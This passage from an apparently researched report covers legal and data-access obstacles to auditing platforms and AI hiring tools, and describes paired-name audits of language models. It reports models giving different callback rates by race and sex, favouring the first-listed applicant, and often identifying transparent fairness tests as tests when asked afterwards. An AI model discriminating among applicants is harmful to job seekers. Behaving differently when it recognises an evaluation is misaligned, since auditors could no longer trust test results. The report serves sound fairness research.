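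X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that studies hate speech online, over scraped tweets. A district judge dismissed the case in March 2024, and X appealed. Law360 reported in *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* that the Ninth Circuit judges appeared sceptical at a 2026 hearing of X's attempt to revive its claims against two nonprofits. One judge questioned the claim for contract damages, and another doubted that the nonprofits could be liable for publishing true information.

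The point about damages matters to auditors, although judges' questions don't decide an appeal. A few thousand page requests cost a platform very little, but it can lose a lot of money if an accurate report drives away advertisers. If the platform can't recover that loss through a contract claim, the claim is worth little. The cost of defending against it may still deter a university or a small charity.

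In May 2024, X lost another scraping case, its suit against Bright Data, a company that sells scraped data. Techdirt's *Musk's ExTwitter Fumbles Copyright Law, Loses Data Scraping Lawsuit* (2024) describes the ruling, which rested partly on copyright grounds. The judge held that X could not use contract law to control the copying of posts whose copyright belongs to its users.

That reasoning helps people who scrape public posts more than people who create fake accounts. In 2022 a court found that the analytics company hiQ Labs had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, in part because its contractors had used false identities. Those contractors were human, so the crowdsourced design that Sandvig and colleagues favoured does not protect an auditor from a contract claim if the testers lie about who they are.

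Some companies have also used the anti-circumvention rule in US copyright law, which forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Reddit and Google both sued scraping companies under it in late 2025. An auditor who logs in normally and records the page faces less legal risk under this rule than one who bypasses a system for blocking bots.

### The right to data in the European Union

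The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives researchers a right to data from services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 40 provides two routes to this data, both limited to research on systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to minors, elections or fundamental rights.

| | Article 40(12) | Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Data | What is publicly accessible on the service | The company's internal data |
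| Who may apply | Researchers, including those at nonprofits | Researchers at a research organisation, after official vetting |
| Who handles the request | The company | A national regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator |

In July 2025, the European Commission adopted the rules for access to internal data in a delegated act, a supplementary regulation. Applicants must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can keep the data secure and commit to publishing their results (European Commission, *Commission adopts delegated act on data access under the Digital Services Act*, 2025).

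With access to platforms' internal data, outside auditors could answer causal questions they now struggle with. Platforms constantly run A/B tests, in which they show different versions of a feature to different groups of users, and researchers have asked to see the records. Where a platform assigned real users at random, auditors using those records would not have to worry about how closely test accounts resemble people. But the records would cover only the comparisons the company chose to make.

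So far this route has produced very little. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) contains notes on a conference talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS. According to the notes, regulators had not approved any Article 40(4) applications by mid-September 2026. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reported in the same month that the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch was already using such access to investigate Google's AI summaries. The two accounts conflict, but neither suggests that many researchers have gained access.

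The route to public data has a longer record, including enforcement against X, which the Commission fined €120 million in December 2025 for breaching the DSA. Bekavac and Palmieri (2026) report in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* that €40 million of this was for failures over researcher access. X had defined eligible researchers too narrowly, handled applications poorly, and restricted how much data researchers could have and for how long. It had also forbidden them by contract to collect data independently.

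In July 2026 the European Commission accepted X's plan to comply with the Digital Services Act. The Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) lists free access to public data, faster screening and new terms that do not prohibit eligible researchers from scraping. The European Board for Digital Services, which advises the Commission, had judged the plan insufficient, mainly because of weaknesses in the proposed audit of X's compliance. The Commission clarified several points and gave X six months to carry out the plan. X is challenging the fine, and Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that the US government will join the challenge.

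Mosnar and colleagues argue that Article 40(12) already permits researchers to break a platform's terms of service when they study systemic risks. X's commitment is narrower. Bekavac and Palmieri note that X has promised to remove a contractual ban, not to grant permission, and that it could still block scrapers by technical means. The Commission's announcement also mentions only scraping, not the fake accounts that a sock-puppet audit requires.

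### Official data compared with what users see

Platforms mostly comply with Article 40(12) by offering research interfaces, through which approved researchers can search a database of posts. If these interfaces contained everything that users see, auditors would have less reason to scrape. In *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) tested whether they do, using one sock puppet on Instagram before the 2024 American presidential election and one on TikTok around the 2025 German federal election. They collected more than 4,000 posts recommended to the two accounts, then looked for the same posts in the official interfaces.

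Bekavac and Palmieri estimate that researchers could get about 75% of the TikTok posts and 50% of the Instagram ones. The Instagram figure reflects a rule that Meta, which owns Instagram, applied for much of the study. Meta gave full access only to posts from accounts with at least 25,000 followers, and 49.35% of the posts in the sock puppet's feed came from smaller ones. Bekavac and Palmieri still highlighted the 50% figure in July 2026, but it no longer describes Meta's rules. Meta lowered the threshold to 1,000 followers in November 2024 and to 100 a year later. The current threshold would exclude only 2.47% of the same posts.

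Deleted posts are a more lasting problem. When Bekavac and Mayer checked the TikTok posts again, between 17.7% and 23.3% were no longer available. At the last check, 54% of the political posts were still online, compared with 79% of the others. A study of election risks often needs the very posts that a platform removes for breaking its rules. Both companies require researchers to delete their own copies once a post disappears.

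The interfaces also leave out much of the information attached to each post. An earlier comparison, from July 2023, found that TikTok's interface supplied 32 data fields, while its website sent 186 to the user's browser. Bekavac and Mayer found that Instagram's interface supplied 100 of 236 fields for a single post. Many of the missing fields may be useless for research, so these counts are a poor measure of how much useful data is missing. But judging by their names, some seem to record moderation decisions, limits on sharing or the detection of AI-generated content, which an auditor would want to know about.

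The study used one account per platform, so it can't show how large the gap is for users in general. A feed of celebrities' posts would have lost far less to the follower threshold. The study does show that the gap exists, and Bekavac and Mayer could measure it only because they had collected the feeds themselves, which conflicted with the companies' research terms. TikTok's terms limit researchers to its official tools and forbid scraping, and both companies restrict combining their research data with data from elsewhere. Researchers who accept these terms to get official access therefore give up the means of checking the data they receive.

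Even a complete database of posts would not replace a sock-puppet audit, because it would not show how the feed changes with a user's age or sex.

### Outside tests of AI models

An auditor who sends résumés to a language model through a paid account needs no false identity and wastes no employer's time. The main constraint is the AI company's terms, which commonly forbid users to bypass safeguards or reverse-engineer the model. The company can enforce these terms by closing the account. Changing the name on a résumé is unlikely to break them, but trying to get around a model's refusal to answer may well break them.

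In March 2024 researchers led by Shayne Longpre asked AI companies for a safe harbour, a promise not to sue people or suspend their accounts for testing models in good faith and reporting problems responsibly. Hundreds of people signed an open letter in support. The proposal was voluntary, so it protects testers only where a company has made the promise, and Longpre and others were still asking for such protection a year later. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend a requested exemption from copyright law's anti-circumvention rule for research on the trustworthiness of AI. It concluded that the rule was not the main source of the researchers' difficulties.

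European law may soon give outside auditors more access to ChatGPT. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated it a very large online search engine and gave OpenAI until January 2027 to comply (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Vermeulen and Lemoine conclude that both routes under Article 40 will then apply. How much of ChatGPT they will cover is less clear, because the designation rests on its search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, and many conversations involve no web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess, but the Commission has not decided whether it does.

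The right to public data is also less useful for auditing a chatbot than a social network, because most of ChatGPT's answers go to one person in private and can't be scraped. An auditor who wants to know whether a name changes the answer will still have to send matched prompts and compare the replies.

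## Testing language models with paired applications

An employer who received the same résumé from both Emily Walsh and Lakisha Washington would notice the duplicate, so experimenters send each employer different résumés and assign the names at random. A language model answers each request without information from earlier ones, unless someone has built a memory into the system. An auditor can therefore cheaply submit the same application for the same job under every name on a list, thousands of times, and see directly whether the answer changes.

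Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, argue that algorithms can make discrimination easier to prove. Managers may lie about why they rejected someone, or may not know why. Anyone with access to an algorithm can rerun its decision with the applicant's sex changed, which is impossible with a manager. Reading the code is not enough to detect discrimination, as Sandvig and colleagues had also concluded.

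Their example is a real estate company that has hired few women. The company says it values experience, and a woman it rejected calls this an excuse. If an algorithm had screened the applicants, her experts could change the sex recorded for each applicant and compare the results. If the results stayed the same, the experts could still ask what the developers had told the algorithm to predict. If it was first-year sales, they could test whether predicting sales over two years would remove the disadvantage to women at little cost to the company.

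This argument depends on access that outsiders seldom have. Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to require companies to store every component of an algorithm, including its training data, and make it available for examination and experiment. They warn that without such rules, discrimination could become even harder to detect. Kim and Eisler point out in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage* that many legal scholars expect this outcome, partly because biased training data can reproduce past discrimination on a large scale.

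Kleinberg and colleagues also had in mind a program that a company trains to predict a chosen outcome. A general-purpose language model has no hiring objective for an expert to inspect, and its training data are usually secret. But anyone with a paid account can run a paired test on it, within the AI company's terms.

### Fourteen models and a yes-or-no question

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They collected about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs, matched to the mix of firms in Kline and colleagues' experiment, and created four pairs of applicants for each. The applicants in a pair had the same schooling, work history, age and sex, and differed only in name. The researchers prompted each model to act as a hiring manager and answer yes or no to whether an applicant should get a telephone interview.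 Each model judged 24,024 pairs, seeing one applicant at a time.

The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, gave the same answer for both applicants in about 94% of the 24,024 pairs. In 953 pairs its answer was yes only for the applicant with the White-sounding name, and in 443 only for the one with the Black-sounding name. The callback gap is therefore (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.12 percentage points.

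McNemar's test shows whether chance could produce such a split. It uses only the discordant pairs, with b for the number that favour one group and c for the number that favour the other:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

If names made no difference, each discordant pair would be like a coin toss. In 1,396 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about √1,396, or 37. Here the two counts differ by 510. The formula subtracts 1 because counts come in whole numbers, which gives (510 − 1)²/1,396, or about 186. By chance, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time.

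The test treats the pairs as independent, but four pairs share each advertisement. So Gao and colleagues repeatedly resampled whole advertisements and got a 95% interval of 1.82 to 2.43 points.

None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. The table shows the gaps for the models whose estimates were published in the text. A negative gap means the model favoured Black names.

| Model | Callback gap, points | Significant after correction for 14 tests |
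|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | Yes |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | No |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.16 | No |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | No |
| Grok-4.1-fast | −0.40 | No |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.61 | Yes |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | Yes |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.70 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | Yes |
| Qwen3.5-397B | −1.04 | Yes |
| GLM-5.1 | −1.60 | Yes |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −3.01 | Yes |

Gender followed a similar pattern. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 other models tested favoured women, Claude 3 Haiku by as much as 5.80 points.

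Gao and colleagues suggest that companies' efforts to train models out of biased behaviour first overshot and then improved. They did not test this plausible explanation, and their comparison between generations relies on a single model from 2023. Two Llama models released four months apart in 2024 differ by almost three points, so something other than age matters too. The intervals account for repeated advertisements but not for repeated names, and a few unusual names could influence the result.

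GPT-3.5-turbo's answers were discordant in 5.8% of pairs, but the name did not necessarily decide all of these cases. Models sometimes change their answer when the prompt stays the same, even at settings meant to prevent this. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites an audit of clinical decisions in which this happened in 2.5% to 23.7% of repeated pairs, depending on the model. Such noise adds discordant pairs in both directions, so it inflates the 5.8% but does not explain the gap.

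### Rating one applicant or ranking four

Earlier audits of language models had found bias both for and against minority groups. Martin Lukk proposed in 2026 that the format of the question might explain some of the disagreement. In his tests on charitable aid, models favoured minority claimants when rating appeals one at a time, but ranked some minority claimants lower when comparing appeals side by side.

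In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, which are newer than the OpenAI and Anthropic models Gao and colleagues had used. For each field, they put 40 different names on each of 12 profiles. The models rated each application from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision on it, and ranked applications in groups of four. For each field and format, the study compared Black, Hispanic and Asian names with White names, and women's names with men's, for a total of 36 planned comparisons.

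None of the 36 was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. In the yes-or-no hiring decisions, the gap between Black and White names was 0.2 percentage points. Each group had 600 decisions across the five models, so the gap amounts to a net difference of about one decision.

Ranking is difficult to test. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed five models the same profile under four names, the models called every such group a tie. To check whether the ties concealed a preference, the researchers also tried profiles that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, and the models tied all of those as well. The instructions allowed ties, and a tie is the right answer for identical applications, so the result doesn't show whether race affects ranking.

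Vohra and Ravikiran therefore disguised the test by grouping four profiles of different quality. They rotated the names so that each race appeared equally often at each quality level and list position. As in the original correspondence test, the effect of race shows up only in the average over many groups.

In these disguised groups, race did not detectably affect rank, but the order of the list did. The applicant listed first gained 0.11 positions on average. In standardised units, this advantage was 0.094, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect, although the difference could be due to chance. An auditor who always listed the White applicant first could easily mistake this advantage for racial bias.

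Even when requests are cheap, an audit has to balance its applications across names. Vohra and Ravikiran's own check on wording produced another false result because its schedule accidentally put Black names on weaker applications. Those applications averaged 2.96 under the original instruction, compared with 3.39 for those with White names. With one rephrased instruction, Black names seemed to score 0.32 points lower than White names, but the difference shrank to 0.01 when the researchers compared names on the same applications.

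### When the model recognises the test

Correspondence tests depend on employers not knowing about them. To find out whether models can tell when they are being tested, Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model a request it had already answered and asked what the request was for. When the models chose from a list of possible purposes, they identified every transparent group, in which the same profile appeared under four names, as a test of fairness. When they answered in their own words, they identified these groups as fairness tests 89% of the time.

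The list was unreliable. When using it, the models also labelled 70% of the disguised groups as fairness tests, along with 74% of similar groups that contained no racial contrast. In their own words, they described only 2% of the disguised groups as fairness tests, and almost none of the single applications. Gao and colleagues' design, which presents applications one at a time, may therefore be less conspicuous than a side-by-side comparison.

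These answers record how a model describes a request afterwards, which may differ from what influenced its decision. They also do not show that recognition caused the ties, because the groups that models recognised were the same ones that had identical content.

### What the null result excludes

A test that finds no disparity may be too weak to detect one. Vohra and Ravikiran checked this by adding artificial disparities of known size to the triage rankings and trying to recover them with their analysis. They estimated an added disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, one of 0.25 as 0.19, and one of 0.10 as 0.08, though the last estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The method can therefore detect large biases, but this check does not show that it can detect the small ones that researchers disagree about.

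An equivalence test provides better evidence because it checks whether the data rule out any effect larger than a margin chosen beforehand. Vohra and Ravikiran used the effects in Lukk's study as margins, which were 0.090 points for ratings and 0.067 positions for rankings. After they added 600 more disguised groups, the data ruled out a penalty for Black names larger than 0.052 positions in hiring rankings. They decided on this extension after seeing the first results, which slightly weakens the evidence. The difference in hiring ratings was at most 0.084 points, just inside the margin.

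For lending and triage, the rankings could reliably detect only effects of at least 0.132 and 0.232 positions, respectively, so they could have missed a penalty as large as Lukk's. There may also be a small advantage for Black names, whose hiring ratings were 0.047 points higher than those of White names, though the interval only just excluded zero before correction.

That would fit the direction of Gao and colleagues' results. Both audits tested Qwen3.5-397B, which favoured Black names by 1.04 points in the earlier one. Their results do not necessarily conflict, because a name can change a yes-or-no answer only when an applicant is near the model's threshold. An audit with twelve profiles may include hardly any such applicants, while one with thousands of advertisements should include many.

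Young and Matthews also found little difference in medicine. They tested 17 models, most or all of them older than the newest in Vohra and Ravikiran's audit, on descriptions of patients in pain. In the larger of their two studies, none of 1,386 comparisons by race and sex was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The models differed far more from one another, prescribing the high opioid dose to the same White male patient in 6% to 93% of responses. However, the estimates for opioid decisions were imprecise, and the smaller study could not exclude racial differences of about 20 percentage points.

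A model can also seem fair because it is bad at judging candidates. Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, audited eight AI platforms and found that several that seemed relatively unbiased could not tell relevant experience from irrelevant experience. Others did show bias, which varied with the job and the combination of race and gender. Such incompetence probably does not explain Vohra and Ravikiran's result, because their models' ratings varied widely between profiles.

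### Résumés without names

Many employers remove names from résumés before screening, but other details can also suggest an applicant's background. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, tested how much the rest of the résumé reveals. They wrote 20 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney and varied only a section of additional information, such as community work and interests. This section hinted at an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background, with three degrees of subtlety. Every version listed English as the only language, because earlier researchers had found that the languages on a résumé reveal a lot about an applicant's background.

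Nine models that anyone can download identified the intended background 75.7% of the time on average. They were always right when the cue was explicit. With the faintest cues, accuracy ranged from 8.6% to 69.0% across the models. Removing names and languages therefore does not stop a model from guessing an applicant's background.

A correct guess does not have to affect the decision. When the same models scored applicants out of 100, any common difference between minority and Anglo applicants was below 0.13 points. The yes-or-no decisions were less informative because most of the models shortlisted everyone.

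The results were very different when the models had to choose between two résumés. The selection-rate ratio relative to Anglo applicants was 0.39, and American employment guidelines treat a ratio below 0.8 as suspect. The disparity disappeared when Chen and Xiao allowed ties, which seven of the nine models chose at least 94% of the time. Chen and Xiao call the ratio spurious because, under forced choice, the models overwhelmingly picked whichever résumé came first.

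They are right that it does not measure discrimination cleanly. But a company with one vacancy must choose between equal applicants, and even a slight preference would matter there. Vohra and Ravikiran also allowed ties throughout, and acknowledge that part of the reversal Lukk found may come from forcing an order.

Results for one cue may not carry over to another, so a test that finds no effect from names does not rule out an effect of race. Young and Matthews cite a study by Manuel Tonneau and colleagues that used 14.8 million prompts and found that different cues for the same group changed models' responses in only partly overlapping ways. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues found that dialect alone could lead models to make racist decisions.

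### From a model to a hiring system

In all these experiments, the researchers wrote the prompt and recorded the model's answer. An employer's system has its own instructions and filters, and usually a recruiter who may ignore the model's score. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, used a test pipeline closer to such a system. The pipeline turns each résumé and job description into a list of numbers, then ranks applicants by how closely the two lists match.

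One audit took 100 fictitious applicants and added signals such as age, disability or place of residence. Scores and shortlists stayed within the audit's limits, but measures of rank stability and ranking quality gave some borderline results. One of these came from the neutral baseline, which had no added signal, so part of the instability is unrelated to bias. When many applicants have nearly the same score, a small change in score can move an applicant several places. Whether the move matters depends on how far down the list a recruiter reads.

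The lawsuit *Mobley v. Workday* shows how hard it is to test a system that employers actually use. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the recruiting software company Workday in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's AI tools and that every one rejected him, as Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reported in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*. His résumé lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college, which the plaintiffs argue could have indicated his race even without a distinctive name.

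Judge Rita Lin rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate but let the case proceed on a theory of disparate impact, which concerns neutral practices that disproportionately harm a protected group. Swapping names on applications cannot settle whether a tool has that effect. According to the court's order in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, one of Workday's tools, Candidate Skills Match, compares an applicant's skills with those in the job posting and gives the employer a label such as "strong", "fair" or "low". If the tool ignores names, both applications in each matched pair will get the same label. Black applicants could still get lower labels on average because of the skills the tool rewards, and those skills might have little to do with the job.

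In *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026) propose measuring disparate impact directly, by checking whether similarly qualified members of different groups get different decisions, even if nobody considered race. This requires data on real applicants and their qualifications, which a test with fictitious applicants does not provide.

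On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to refuse to let the plaintiffs sue as a class, and to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who had joined the age claim. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings, in which Workday argues that two different companies built the three disputed features, that each customer chooses whether to switch them on and how to configure them, and that recruiters decide whom to reject. Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the people in that group. The court has not ruled on these arguments, and a hearing is set for 9 March 2027.

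Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features made no difference. The plaintiffs say that in 2024 Workday's system handled more than 356 million applications and 27 million job offers, so most applications would fail with or without the features. A useful test would compare the success rates of similar applicants at the two kinds of employer.

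An outsider could send matched applications to employers that use Workday, as Kline and colleagues did with large firms. The callback gap would combine the effects of the software, the employer's settings and the recruiter. Separating these effects requires the access that Kleinberg and colleagues wanted the law to guarantee, and even a lawsuit may not provide enough of it. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data the company provided contained no ages.
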